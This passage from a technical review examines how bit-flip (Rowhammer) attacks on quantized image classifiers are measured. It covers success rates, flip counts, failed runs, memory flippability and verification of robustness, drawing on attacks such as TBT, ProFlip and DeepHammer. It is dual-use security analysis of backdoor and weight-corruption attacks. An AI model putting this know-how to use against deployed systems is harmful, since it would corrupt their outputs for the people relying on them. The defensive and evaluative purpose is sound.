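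The held-out images may not have been fully separate from the search, for two reasons. The search stopped when the success rate passed 99.99% or stayed the same for three rounds, so if that rate was measured on the held-out images, they influenced when the search stopped. Also, in their comparison with other attacks, Rakin and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 rates of the 1-to-1 versions were measured on 1,000 images. That is every test image in the source class, which doesn't fit a split into halves.

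For TBT, Rakin and colleagues gave the attacker a random batch of 128 test images on CIFAR-10 and three batches of 256 on ImageNet. They describe the success rate as a percentage of test samples and mention no separate held-out set, so the attacker's images may also have been used to measure it. As with accuracy, such a small overlap hardly affects the result.

Chen and colleagues took ProFlip's 256 attack images from the training set and measured success on test images, so the two sets did not overlap. The search stopped once the success rate on the attack images reached 94%. In their main results, the rate on test images ranged from 94.3% to 97.9%, so the flips also worked on images not used in the search. The size of the attack set made little difference. On ResNet-18, ProFlip reached 95.7% with 64 images and 97.9% with 256, and adding more images did not change the rate.

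Bai and colleagues found a slightly larger effect. In their triggered samples attack on CIFAR-10, they raised the flip limit if the success rate on the attack set was below 98%. The average success rate over all test images was 96.06% for the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 95.59% for the 8-bit VGG-16. The search could also end without reaching 98%, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap. But the success rate rose with attack set size up to about 200 images, and they suggest that flips and triggers found with more images generalize better.

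In the single sample attack, the attacker cares only about the image used in the search, so there are no unseen images in this sense, and its 100% success rate applies only to that exact file. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* gives the example of an attacker who wants to control how a face recognition system classifies one specific input. If the system takes a new photograph of the face each time, the relevant rate is the share of new photographs assigned to the chosen class, which the 1,000 attacks don't measure.

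### The average and the hardest class

TBT's success rate on CIFAR-10 depends strongly on the target class. Using ResNet-18, 150 weights selected for alteration and the same trigger area for every class, Rakin and colleagues found rates from 80.82% for class 6 to 99.20% for class 0, with an average of 92.2%. They used class 2, at 93.41%, for their later experiments. It is a fair choice as a typical case, but its results don't show the lower success rates for some other classes.

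They suspected that the trigger's position caused the lower rates, since the trigger may cover a part of the image that matters only for some classes. Moving it from the bottom right to the top left raised the attack success rate for class 6 to 96.41%. With the best of three positions for each of the four weakest classes, the lowest rate among all ten classes is 91.91%. These results support their explanation, but an attacker who chooses the position using the test images should expect a slightly lower rate on new images.

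An average can also hide a complete failure. Bai and colleagues ran TBT against a 4-bit VGG-16 on ImageNet with five target classes and report a success rate of 75.95% with a standard deviation of 42.42 points. Five numbers between 0 and 100 can only have that average and spread if the lowest is about 2% or less. Four classes near 95% and one near zero would fit almost exactly. So none of the five attacks had a 76% success rate, and an attacker who needs a particular class can't tell from the average whether it is the one that fails.

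ProFlip's success rates are much more even, from 94% to 97.3% across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, largely because Chen and colleagues continued each search until the success rate reached 94% on the attack set. The classes differed more in the number of flips needed, which ranged from 4 to 12.

An attacker who needs a particular class, such as one traffic sign, should look at the success rate for that class or at the lowest rate across classes, rather than the average. Someone testing a defence should report the highest rate, because an attacker who is free to choose the target will choose the most vulnerable class. For example, a defence may cut the average success rate to 20% but leave one target class at 95%.

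## The number of flips

The flip count includes every flip an attack performs, while the Hamming distance counts only the bits that end up changed. If an attack flips stored bit b a total of m_b times, then

$$N_{\text{flip}} = \sum_b m_b \qquad D_H = \sum_b \left(m_b \bmod 2\right)$$

A bit that flips an even number of times ends at its original value and adds nothing to the Hamming distance. The flip count is therefore never smaller than the Hamming distance, and the two always differ by an even number.

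Progressive bit search can flip a bit and later flip it back, because it recalculates the gradients in every round. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 may raise the loss early on, and changing it back may raise the loss further once other weights have changed. This is rare. Rakin and colleagues list the number of flips and the number of bits that end up changed for 60 runs of the Bit-Flip Attack on CIFAR-10, and the two numbers differ in only one run. In that run, on a 4-bit ResNet-56, the attack made 23 flips but left only 21 bits changed, most likely because it flipped one bit twice.

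An attacker who plans the attack on a copy of the network can leave out such a pair of flips, because only the final weights matter. The Hamming distance is then the number of flips the attacker has to make in the victim's memory. The single sample attack of Bai and colleagues solves for the final value of each bit, with an upper limit on the Hamming distance, so no bit flips twice and the number of flips always equals the Hamming distance.

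Both numbers can differ from the number of altered weights, because an attack can change more than one bit in the same weight. When *DeepNcode* repeated several attacks thousands of times, about 20% of the weights altered by the Bit-Flip Attack had more than one changed bit. For the targeted attacks, the share was below 1%.

### The stopping rule

The flip count of an untargeted attack depends on how far accuracy has to fall. If A_k is the accuracy after k flips, the count for a threshold τ is

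$$N(\tau) = \min\{k : A_k < \tau\}$$

Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the threshold matters. They trained ResNet-20 and VGG-11 five times each on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights. They then ran the Bit-Flip Attack five times on each network, with a different random attack set of 256 images each time. Averaging their results over the 25 attacks on each architecture gives:

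| Accuracy to fall below | Flips, ResNet-20 | Flips, VGG-11 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 8.5 | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| 11% | 19.0 | 73.0 | 3.8 |

With a threshold of 11%, VGG-11 appears almost four times as resistant as ResNet-20. With a threshold of 75%, the two are nearly equal.

The difference arises because accuracy falls steeply at first and then levels off as it approaches chance. As VGG-11's accuracy fell from 75% to 50%, each flip lowered it by about six percentage points. Between 25% and 11%, it took about four flips to lower it by one point. This final drop accounted for 79% of all the flips for VGG-11 and 55% for ResNet-20.

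A flat curve also makes the count unstable, because a small difference in accuracy can shift the threshold crossing by many flips. When Hector and colleagues attacked each VGG-11 network with five attack sets, the standard deviation of the count was between 9 and 52 flips at the 11% threshold, depending on the network, and between 1.5 and 4.2 flips at the 25% threshold.

Hector and colleagues therefore argue that the near-chance threshold is a poor criterion. They question why an attacker would make dozens of extra flips to lower accuracy from 25% to 11% when the network is already unusable. They also object that the usual setup lets the attacker flip as many bits as needed, although real fault attacks can make only a limited number of flips. They recommend several thresholds or a flip budget, a limit on the number of flips that is set before the attack starts.

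Rakin and colleagues' threshold of 11% is still defensible. An untargeted attack has completely succeeded when accuracy is near chance, whereas any higher threshold requires a judgement about how much damage is enough. A network with 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is right two and a half times as often as guessing, and it might still be somewhat useful in a larger system that combines its output with other evidence. Many later papers also use the 11% threshold, so dropping it would make new results harder to compare with old ones.

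But the threshold for "near chance" varies. It is usually 11% on CIFAR-10, one percentage point above chance, and 0.2% on ImageNet, 0.1 points above chance. *DeepNcode* uses 1.2% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, which is 0.2 points above chance. Where the accuracy curve is flat, a small change in the threshold can greatly change the number of flips needed. In *DeepNcode*'s successful runs against an 8-bit VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, getting below 1.2% took between 60 and 1,106 flips.

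With a flip budget, the researcher fixes the number of flips and reports the accuracy that remains, instead of fixing the accuracy and counting flips. This avoids the long wait for accuracy to fall to chance, but the choice of budget can affect the comparison, just as the choice of threshold does. With a budget of three flips, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 would look about equally vulnerable, since both end up near 75% accuracy. With 15 flips, VGG-11 would typically be near 25%, while ResNet-20 would usually be well below that.

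Plotting accuracy after every flip seems best, because readers can then apply their own threshold or budget. If there is only room for a few numbers, the flips needed to reach 50%, 25% and near-chance accuracy would show most of the curve's shape.

The number of flips in a targeted attack also depends on the threshold for success. T-BFA's attacks on a single source class normally continue until the success rate is at least 99.99%, whereas ProFlip stops at 94%. Part of any difference between their flip counts could come from the extra flips T-BFA needs for the last few images.

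### Failed runs

An attack run that never reaches its goal has no count of the flips needed to reach it. Researchers can leave the run out of the average or count the flips it made before it stopped, and the choice can change which attack looks better.

In a hypothetical example, an attack succeeds with 12 flips in half of its runs and gives up after 64 flips in the other half. Its average is 12 flips over the successful runs and 38 over all runs. A second attack that always succeeds with 20 flips looks worse than the first when only successful runs are averaged, but better when all runs are.

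More generally, let p be the share of runs that succeed, s their average flip count and L the limit at which failed runs stop. Then

$$\bar N_{\text{success}} = s \qquad \bar N_{\text{all}} = p\,s + (1-p)\,L$$

The average over successful runs leaves out the failed runs. The average over all runs includes them, but it depends on the limit L. If the failed runs in the example had continued to 200 flips without success, the average would have risen from 38 to 106, even though the attack was no less effective. A failed run shows only that this search needed more than L flips, so counting it as L flips understates the difficulty.

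An attacker who has to start again after each failure would care about a third number, the expected flips per success:

$$s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,L$$

In the example this is 76, because there is on average one failed run of 64 flips for every successful run of 12. This figure matters only if the attacker discovers the failure after flipping bits in the victim's memory. An attacker who runs the search on a copy of the model can discard failed runs without flipping any of the victim's bits.

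For most attacks, *DeepNcode* records flip counts only for successful runs. An early version of the single sample attack succeeded only once in 200 attempts against a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-100, and the 8-bit results omit that combination. Omitting it was sensible, since an average based on one success would have been nearly meaningless, but a reader who sees only the table of flip counts would miss one of the most resistant cases.

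A limit on the search can also lower the average number of flips, even when the table shows no failures. For the Bit-Flip Attack on VGG-11 with CIFAR-10, *DeepNcode*'s largest count is exactly 200 for both the 4-bit and the 8-bit network, which suggests that a limit cut the longest runs short. If so, the averages of 79.8 and 105.7 flips are too low.

The stealthy version of T-BFA shows what can happen when unsuccessful runs do enter the average. *DeepNcode* kept T-BFA's usual stopping rule and recorded the flip count whether a run ended at a success rate of 99.99% or because the rate had stalled for three rounds. For the ordinary 1-to-1 version, every recorded run reached 100%. The results for 8-bit networks were:

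| Network and dataset | Flips, ordinary version | Flips, stealthy version | Success rate, stealthy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 13.77 | 16.34 | 97.51% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 83.29 | 5.60 | 5.83% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 33.16 | 3.99 | 5.72% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 150.13 | 3.19 | 0.52% |

The stealthy attack almost never worked on the last network, even though it looks 47 times as efficient as the ordinary one if only flips are counted. A run that makes no progress stops after three flips, so an average of 3.19 means that nearly all runs stalled immediately. Only the ResNet-20 row allows a fair comparison. There the stealthy attack needed slightly more flips, as expected, because it also has to protect the other classes.

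When every run succeeds, the average number of flips does not depend on how failed runs are counted. Bai and colleagues' single sample attack succeeded in every run on the 8-bit ResNet-18, so its average of 7.37 flips is unambiguous. T-BFA succeeded 79.3% of the time on the same images, so its average flip count would be hard to interpret without knowing how the failed runs were counted.

The median is often a better summary than either average. In Rakin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, for example, five runs on a 4-bit ResNet-44 took 14, 14, 15, 16 and 50 flips. The median is 15, while the mean is 21.8, higher than four of the five runs. The median can also be computed when some runs fail, as long as more than half succeed, because the failed runs can be ranked above the middle one without knowing exactly how many flips they would have needed.

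A curve showing the share of runs that succeed within each number of flips would be even more informative. The untargeted success rate that Abumandour and colleagues report is one point on this curve, the share of runs that succeed within 32 flips for image and speech networks.

### A reported count is an upper bound

For any network and goal, there is some smallest number of flips that would be enough. For an untargeted attack with threshold τ, it is

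$$N^{*}(\tau) = \min\{D_H(\theta,\theta') : A(\theta') < \tau\}$$

where θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the altered ones. An attack that succeeds with 13 flips proves that N* is at most 13. It doesn't show that 12 flips, or three, would fail.

A network of ordinary size has too many combinations of bits to check them all, and a greedy search such as progressive bit search can miss a pair of bits that do a lot of harm only when flipped together.

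Repeated runs give some idea of how far the number of flips a search finds can exceed the minimum needed. When Rakin and colleagues attacked one 8-bit ResNet-20 with five random attack sets, the search needed 7, 10, 10, 12 and 17 flips. The true minimum for that network is therefore at most 7, and the average of 11.2 overestimates it by at least four flips. The size of the attack set also affected the results, but with no clear pattern. On ResNet-18, 128 images gave the strongest attack, and 32 images did better than 256.

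The average number of flips across runs is useful for comparing search methods because it describes what a typical run of the attack achieves. The lowest count gives the tightest bound on how fragile the network is. It tends to fall as the number of runs increases, so a paper that reports it should also give the number of runs.

Hector and colleagues found a case in which the standard method, progressive bit search, used more flips than necessary. They built a digit classifier with one convolutional layer, which applies small filters across the image, followed by four fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer. Progressive bit search put almost all of its flips into the last layer. When they restricted the same search to the first layer, it needed over 50 fewer flips to reduce accuracy to 20%.

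Restricting an attack to the first layer can't lower the minimum number of flips, because an attacker who may change any layer can choose to change only the first. The result therefore proves that the unrestricted search had missed an attack that needs far fewer flips. Hector and colleagues attribute this to the way the search ranks bits. The gradients were initially largest in the last layer, so flips there ranked highest when each was evaluated alone. But an error in the first layer passes through every later layer and can grow on the way, and the search can't predict how several such errors will combine.

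Restricting the search to the first layer doesn't always reduce the number of flips. On a similar classifier without the convolutional layer, the restricted search needed about 40 more flips than the standard one to reach 50% accuracy. Rakin and colleagues had earlier found that 20 flips in the first layer of a VGG-16 reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10.06%, while 20 in the last layer left it at 84.61%. But the restriction didn't help on that network, since the unrestricted search needed only 15 flips to reach about 10%. Each successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum number of flips, so it's best to run several searches and keep the lowest count.

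Overestimating the number of flips needed matters more for defences than for attacks. If an attack paper reports too many flips, the network is even more fragile than reported. If a defence raises the flip count, the network may be harder to damage, or the defence may only have made one particular search less effective. Hector and colleagues warn that relying on the standard search can give a false sense of robustness.

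The *DeepNcode* defence stores each 4-bit weight as a longer codeword, chosen so that the most common harmful changes require many flips. With the 7-bit version of the code, changing a weight from −1 to 7 takes seven flips instead of one. To estimate the protection, the paper counts how many flips the code would need for the same weight changes that an attack made in the unprotected network. For the targeted attacks, the average flip count rises by a factor of 6.3 to 7.

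But an attacker who knows the code could choose other changes. According to the paper's list of distances, changing −1 to 6 takes only three flips, although it moves the weight almost as far as changing it to 7. A search designed for the protected network would therefore probably find attacks that need fewer flips than the reported ones. The code does guarantee that changing any weight to another valid value takes at least three flips. This minimum is still an obstacle, and a more reliable one than the average increase, because it doesn't depend on how good the attacker's search is.

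### What formal verification can prove

A lower bound on the number of flips requires a proof that no smaller attack exists. Zhang and colleagues' BFAVerifier can provide such proofs in a limited setting. The user specifies a network, a set of inputs and a property, such as "the network assigns all these inputs to class 7". BFAVerifier tries to prove that the property still holds after any change of up to one, two or four bits in any single parameter.

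It first replaces one parameter with the range of values that the allowed flips could produce. For a single flip in a 4-bit weight of −1, these are the range from −5 to −1 and the separate value 7. It then calculates limits on the network's outputs for all values in the range at once. If the correct class still has the highest output everywhere within those limits, the parameter is proven safe. Failing this check doesn't show that an attack exists, because the limits are deliberately too wide.

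The second step checks the parameters that the first couldn't prove safe. It expresses the network and the allowed flips as linear constraints, some with variables that can only be 0 or 1, and gives them to a standard solver. For networks with the common ReLU activation function, the solver either finds a harmful flip or proves that there is none, if it finishes within the time limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at one hour per task.

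| Networks and task | Tasks | Proved safe | Attack found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six 8-bit digit classifiers with 8,280 to 52,460 parameters; one flip, single images | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Two digit classifiers with about 110,000 and 130,000 parameters, at 4 and 8 bits; up to four flips, images and small regions around them | 720 | 612 | 20 | 88 |
| 8-bit aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons; up to four flips, regions of inputs | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

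The first row gives exact information that an attack alone could not. In 69 of the 120 cases, one flip is enough to change the prediction for the image, so the minimum is exactly one. In the other 51, the minimum is at least two. Larger networks were not always safer. All 20 images were safe in the network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons, but with five such layers, each image's prediction could be changed by a single flip.

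The proofs take a long time for such small networks. On a graphics processor, the first step averaged between 30 seconds and six minutes per task for the networks in the first row. For the two larger classifiers, it took about 12 minutes for a single image and 34 minutes for a small region around one. Larger regions caused most of the timeouts, because the method has to cover every input in the region as well as every flip.

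A proof against any four flips in one parameter gives a lower bound of only two flips, because an attack that flips one bit in each of two parameters might still succeed. Extending the method to two parameters is difficult because the number of possible attacks grows quickly. The smallest network in the table has about 66,000 possible single flips, but about 2.2 billion ways to flip one bit in each of two parameters.

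The proofs also concern particular inputs rather than accuracy on a test set. Proofs for separate images can be combined, so no single flip can reduce the three-layer network's accuracy on the 20 images that passed. Attacks can't be combined this way, because a different flip may have changed each of the 20 predictions in the five-layer network. The result therefore doesn't show that one flip would ruin that network's accuracy.

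This leaves a wide gap between the number of flips an attack uses and the minimum that can be proved necessary for the networks in most attack papers. ResNet-18 has about 90 times as many weights as the larger classifier in the second row, and the Bit-Flip Attack spreads its flips over several of those weights. The attack's 13 flips are an upper bound on the minimum, and a proof about single parameters could at best show that the minimum is more than one.

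## Flip count as a measure of the attacker's cost

Researchers usually treat a low flip count as a sign of an efficient attack. Each flip on a real machine takes time and may alert somebody, so an attack with fewer flips should be easier to carry out. Bai and colleagues give both reasons for limiting flips in their attacks, and mention suspicious cache activity as one thing a monitor could detect. Galil and colleagues add that some hardware faults are too sporadic for large, coordinated sets of flips.

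In *Aegis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call the flip count an important metric of an attack's difficulty or cost. They designed their defence to increase the number of flips an attack needs rather than to prevent attacks altogether, and report that ProFlip needed 35 times as many flips to reach a similar success rate.

### Time and detection

In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) timed the flips in an untargeted attack on a real machine. They attacked the same 8-bit VGG-16 with three different sets of bits. Thirteen flips took 66 seconds, 18 took 82 and 20 took 96, or roughly five seconds per flip. But finding the memory cells that could flip had taken about five hours for each of the module's 16 sections, and the search for one set of bits took about two minutes. Going from 20 flips to 13 therefore saved half a minute in an attack that took hours to prepare. The saving matters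 more if the attacker can prepare in advance and only has to make the flips while the victim's network is running.

The time an attack takes also depends on where the flips are. Computers handle memory in pages, which here are blocks of 4 KB, or 32,768 bits. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of pages beside the number of flips because the number of pages directly affects how long an attack takes. Its triggered attack on an 8-bit VGG-16 made 201 flips on 48 pages of one memory module and 391 flips on 23 pages of another. The second attack needed almost twice as many flips on about half as many pages, so which attack appears to take more effort depends on the measure used.

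The argument about detection is weaker. If each flip had an independent probability q of being noticed, N flips would all escape notice with probability (1 − q)^N. At q = 1%, this is 88% for 13 flips and 37% for 100. But many defences don't work this way. A defence that compares signatures of the original and current weights can detect any change to the weights it covers, so one flip may be as visible as 50. It misses any number of flips in parameters it doesn't cover. In an untargeted attack, the network's errors are also likely to attract attention whether 2 flips caused them or 20. Galil and colleagues accept this, and by stealth they mean that the victim can't easily trace the errors to a cause.

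### Exact bits and any bit

The main objection is that some flips are harder to achieve than others. Only a small share of a memory module's cells can flip, and their positions vary between modules. Abumandour and colleagues cite measurements of 40 modules, which had between 0.11 and 2,065 flippable bits per million, with a median of 33. An attack that needs to flip one particular bit works only if that bit is stored in a flippable cell.

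Abumandour and colleagues model the chance of this. Suppose each cell is flippable with probability p, the attacker knows the flippable cells in m pages of memory, and the attack needs r exact bits on r different pages of the network's data. Each bit then has m/r candidate pages, and all r bits have to find a match:

$$P_{\text{exact}} = \left(1-(1-p)^{m/r}\right)^{r}$$

If the attacker instead accepts a flip at any bit in a target group, and the pages that hold the group contain ℓ target bits on average, the probability of landing at least one flip is

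$$P_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-p)^{m\ell}$$

The model assumes that the attacker examines 1 GiB of memory, or 262,144 pages. At 0.01 flippable bits per million, Abumandour and colleagues find that the probability of being able to flip one exact bit is about 0.0026. For 28 exact bits, the average number of flips that the Bit-Flip Attack needs on a ResNet-20, it is 2 × 10^−113. The probability of being able to flip at least one bit in the target group is 0.948 to 1.000 across six image and speech networks. By the formula, a probability of 0.948 requires only about 1,100 target bits on a page of 32,768 bits.

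Applying the same formulas to the median and the most vulnerable of the 40 modules gives the other two rows of this table:

| Flippable bits per million | 1 exact bit | 13 exact bits | 28 exact bits | Any target bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0026 | 9 × 10^−49 | 2 × 10^−113 | 0.948 to 1.000 |
| 33 | 0.9998 | 0.00008 | 8 × 10^−17 | about 1 |
| 2,065 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

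The lowest rate is a severe test, since even the least vulnerable of the 40 modules had 11 times as many flippable bits. An attacker who needs to flip one exact bit would almost always find a match on the median module, and one who needs 28 exact bits could easily match them all on the most vulnerable module.

When flippable cells are rare, however, a longer attack can be much easier than a shorter one. In a simplified example, let each bit have an independent probability q = 0.0026 of matching a flippable cell. An attack that needs one exact bit succeeds 0.26% of the time. Another attack needs k = 3 flips, but any three of n = 1,000 bits will do. Its probability of success is

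$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}q^{i}(1-q)^{n-i} \approx 0.48$$

The three-flip attack is nearly 200 times as likely to work. If it needed to flip three specific bits, its probability of success would be about two in 100 million.

Being able to accept any bit in a group helps the attacker only if most bits in the group do serious damage. This is true of the small groups of high-precision parameters that Abumandour and colleagues target, but not of ordinary 8-bit weights. Landing one flip also doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. In their simulations at 0.01 flippable bits per million, the share of runs that reached chance accuracy varied by network and was at most 84%.

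The figure for 28 exact bits applies to an attacker who chooses the bits without knowing which cells can flip. Yao and colleagues limited their search to bits that could flip on their machine. With this limit, the attack on ResNet-20 took 21 flips, compared with 20 in theory without it. But their memory was highly vulnerable, and the attack failed when they kept only 0.1% of the flippable cells they had found.

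Abumandour and colleagues included this method in their simulations. At the two lowest vulnerability levels, it flipped more bits than their own method on every network. But at the lowest level it did not reduce any network to chance accuracy, presumably because the few bits it could flip were not the damaging ones.

### Flips on the same page

Exact bits are even harder to match when several are on one page, because a single page of memory has to have flippable cells in all the right positions. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, estimate the probability of finding such a page. With an average of f flippable cells per page, S bits per page and N pages to choose from, the probability for k bits is

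$$P_k = 1-\left(1-\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{f-i}{S-i}\right)^{N}$$

In 128 MB of their memory, with 34 flippable cells per page, this is about 1 for one bit, 0.03 for two and 0.00003 for three. They therefore designed a triggered attack that needs only one flip on any page. To compare it with other attacks, they worked out which planned flips their memory allowed and measured the success rate with only those flips. Their results for an 8-bit ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 include two versions of their own method:

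| Attack | Planned flips | Success rate with all of them | Possible flips | Success rate with those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 210 | 89.66% | 1 | 8.42% |
| Tol and colleagues, without the limit of one bit per weight | 39 | 98.75% | 10 | 20.22% |
| Tol and colleagues, full method | 95 | 91.46% | 95 | 89.58% |

On this memory, the attack with 39 flips mostly fails, but readers who saw only the planned flips and their success rates would choose it over the one with 95. TBT does worse because all 210 of its flips are on one page.

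The limit of one flip per page doesn't hold for every module. Tol and colleagues also examined a module with about 109 flippable cells per page, for which their formula gives a probability of about 0.3 for two bits on the same page, but only about 0.001 for three.

### Planned flips and actual flips

A real attack can also flip bits that the attacker didn't choose. Roy and colleagues ran Tol and colleagues' method against an 8-bit VGG-16 on three memory modules and counted 539, 3,409 and 3,341 changed bits, although the number of pages stayed between 95 and 112. The success rate was about 63% on each module. Tol and colleagues had reported 90.85% with 100 flips for the same architecture, but each team trained its own networks, so the unwanted flips may not explain the whole difference.

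Unwanted flips can do more harm in floating-point networks than in quantized ones. Roy and colleagues tested OneFlip, an attack that plans a single flip, on a floating-point VGG-16 with a clean accuracy of 93.34%. On three modules, it left the network with 75.2%, 52.5% and 66.7% accuracy, which is poor for a triggered attack. Their own attack uses many more flips but accounts for unwanted ones when choosing pages, and it kept accuracy above 85% on all three modules with a success rate above 90%. These tests come from the developers of the rival method, but the wide variation between modules suggests that a planned count of one is a poor predictor of an attack's outcome.

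To describe how well an attack fits a particular memory, Tol and colleagues propose the DRAM match rate:

$$r_{\text{match}} = \frac{n_{\text{match}}}{N_{\text{flip}}}\left(1-\frac{\delta}{S}\right)\times 100$$

Here n_match is the number of planned flips that the memory allows and δ is the number of accidental flips on a page. The first part is useful, and gives TBT only 0.48% on ResNet-32. The second part hardly changes with accidental flips, since 30 of them on a page lower the rate by less than 0.1%, whatever their effect on the network. Reporting the number of accidental flips separately, and measuring accuracy and success rate with those flips included, would be more informative.

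### Knowledge, data and computation

The flip count also leaves out what the attacker has to know and calculate beforehand. Four untargeted attacks show how much this varies:

| Attack | Knowledge of the weights | Sample of data | Bits that have to flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-Flip Attack | Yes | Yes | Exact bits |
| DeepHammer | Yes | Yes | Exact bits, chosen from those that can flip |
| Galil and colleagues, simplest version | Yes | No | Exact bits |
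| Abumandour and colleagues | No | No | Any bit in the target group |

The attacker's knowledge of the weights may also go out of date. Some operators keep training a network while it is in use, and Abumandour and colleagues found that 50 more rounds of training changed up to 40.1% of the 8-bit weights. A list of bits chosen from the old weights may no longer work after that. Abumandour and colleagues instead choose targets by size and number format, which this training doesn't change.

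The amount of computation varies just as widely. Progressive bit search recalculates gradients for every flip, while the simplest attack by Galil and colleagues ranks weights mainly by their size and position and never runs the network. A second version calculates gradients once, from a single run on random input. This difference matters much more to an attacker who has to do the calculations on the victim's machine, where repeated runs could raise suspicion, than to one with a copy of the network and plenty of time.

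### When flip counts are comparable

Flip count is still useful for comparing attacks under the same threat model, meaning the same assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. If two attacks both need exact bits on separate pages, the formula for P_exact never gives the one with more flips a higher probability. The size of the difference depends on the memory module. A 13-flip attack is about a trillion times as likely as a 28-flip attack to find all its bits on the median module, but the two are practically equal on the most vulnerable one.

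The planned count also does not depend on the machine, so anyone with the network and the attack code can check it without special hardware. The match rate and the number of accidental flips vary even between memory modules of the same model, so a ranking based on one module might not hold for another. The planned count is probably the better choice for comparing search methods.

Estimating the attacker's cost takes more than the flip count. A paper should also state whether the attack needs exact bits or accepts any bit in a group, how many pages the flips cover, and the largest number of required bits on one page. It should say what the attacker knows about the weights, what data the search uses and how long the search takes. If the researchers test the attack on real memory, they should repeat the test on several modules and report the share of cells that can flip, with separate counts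 for planned flips that succeeded and accidental flips.

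## Trade-offs between the three measures

An attacker can often improve one of the three measures by accepting a worse result on another. Bai and colleagues make this choice explicit in their single sample and triggered samples attacks, which find the bits to flip by solving one optimization problem:

$$\min_{\hat b,\,q}\;\lambda_1 L_1(\hat b,q)+\lambda_2 L_2(\hat b)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad D_H(b,\hat b)\le k$$

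Here b is the list of stored bits that the attacker may change, b̂ is the same list after the attack, and q is the trigger, which the single sample attack doesn't use. The success loss L_1 is large when the attacked inputs are far from the target class. The loss on other inputs, L_2, is large when the altered network misclassifies a sample of ordinary images (128 on CIFAR-10 and 512 on ImageNet). The losses replace success rate and accuracy because the search needs quantities that change smoothly, and a count of images changes in jumps. The limit k applies directly to the Hamming distance.

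### What the weights and the flip limit do

Only the ratio of λ_1 to λ_2 matters, since doubling both doesn't change which bits are best. For the single sample attack, the success loss is

$$L_1=\max(\tau-p_t+\delta,\,0)+\max(p_s-\tau+\delta,\,0)$$

where p_t and p_s are the network's outputs for the target class and the correct class after the flips. The threshold τ is the highest output that any class other than the correct one had before the flips, and δ is a safety margin. The loss reaches zero once the target output is at least δ above τ and the correct class's output is at least δ below it. The network then has to choose the target class, because the attack leaves all the other outputs unchanged. Beyond that point, more flips can only help by protecting accuracy on other inputs.

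Bai and colleagues varied the weights λ_1 and λ_2 in attacks on an 8-bit ResNet-20, with a limit of 20 flips. For the single sample attack, they kept λ_1 at 1 and varied λ_2. The success rate stayed at 100% while λ_2 was below 20, and higher values gave better accuracy but more failed attacks. For the triggered samples attack, they kept λ_2 at 1 and raised λ_1, which increased the success rate, lowered accuracy and used more flips. They considered values of λ_1 between 20 and 100 a reasonable compromise.

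The order of the search also affects the trade-off. After a failure, the single sample attack lowers λ_2 several times, sacrificing accuracy, before it allows more flips. This may partly explain why it has the fewest flips in all six of Bai and colleagues' comparisons with other methods on CIFAR-10 but the highest accuracy in only two.

*Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* plots the trade-offs for an early version of the attack. At a fixed 100% success rate, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of flips increased. The paper concludes that limiting flips is essential for stealth. However, a limit of 20 flips permits every attack that a limit of 10 permits, so the best possible accuracy can't fall as the limit rises. The decline must come from the loss weights, which also varied along the curve, or from the search, which may miss the best solution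 or fit its small sample of images too closely. With about ten flips, a higher success rate came with significantly lower accuracy.

Raising post-attack accuracy doesn't always lower the attack success rate by much. Chen and colleagues raised the weight that ProFlip's search gives to clean images from 1 to 8 when attacking ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 89.44% to 90.38%, the success rate fell from 97.68% to 96.31%, and the number of flips rose from 11 to 12. At a weight of 4, accuracy and success rate were both higher than at a weight of 1, with one extra flip.

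### Good results on one measure alone

An attacker who flips no bits leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, which is the ideal result for both post-attack accuracy and number of flips. Only the success rate shows that there was no attack. But a high success rate is easy to achieve if the attacker doesn't need to preserve accuracy.

Bai and colleagues' retraining baseline for triggered attacks, which has no limit on flips, gives real examples of both:

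| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the attack | Success rate | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit ResNet-18, ImageNet | 66.77% | 66.50% | 0.05% | 705.8 |
| 8-bit VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.20% | 19.77% | 97.97% | 2,130.7 |
| 8-bit ResNet-18 with piece-wise clustering, ImageNet | 63.62% | 0.10% | 100% | 1,047.6 |

On the 4-bit ResNet-18, the attack flipped about 700 bits but barely reduced accuracy on ordinary images and failed to send images with the trigger to the target class. On the VGG-16, it nearly always sent images with the trigger to the target class, but accuracy on ordinary images fell so low that the network was useless for them.

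The last row comes from a test of piece-wise clustering, a training method that defends a network by removing weights close to zero. The figures fit a network that, after the attack, gives every image the target label, which is correct for only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Bai and colleagues say that the attack turned the network into a random output generator, and take this as a sign that the defence works. But a network with random outputs would send about 0.1% of triggered images to the target class, and this one sent all of them. The defence made a stealthy attack harder, but the attacker still had full control over the label.

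### Dominance

Some comparisons don't require any decision about which measure matters most. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. With A′ for post-attack accuracy and N for the flip count, attack 1 dominates attack 2 if

$$A'_1\ge A'_2,\qquad \text{ASR}_1\ge \text{ASR}_2,\qquad N_1\le N_2$$

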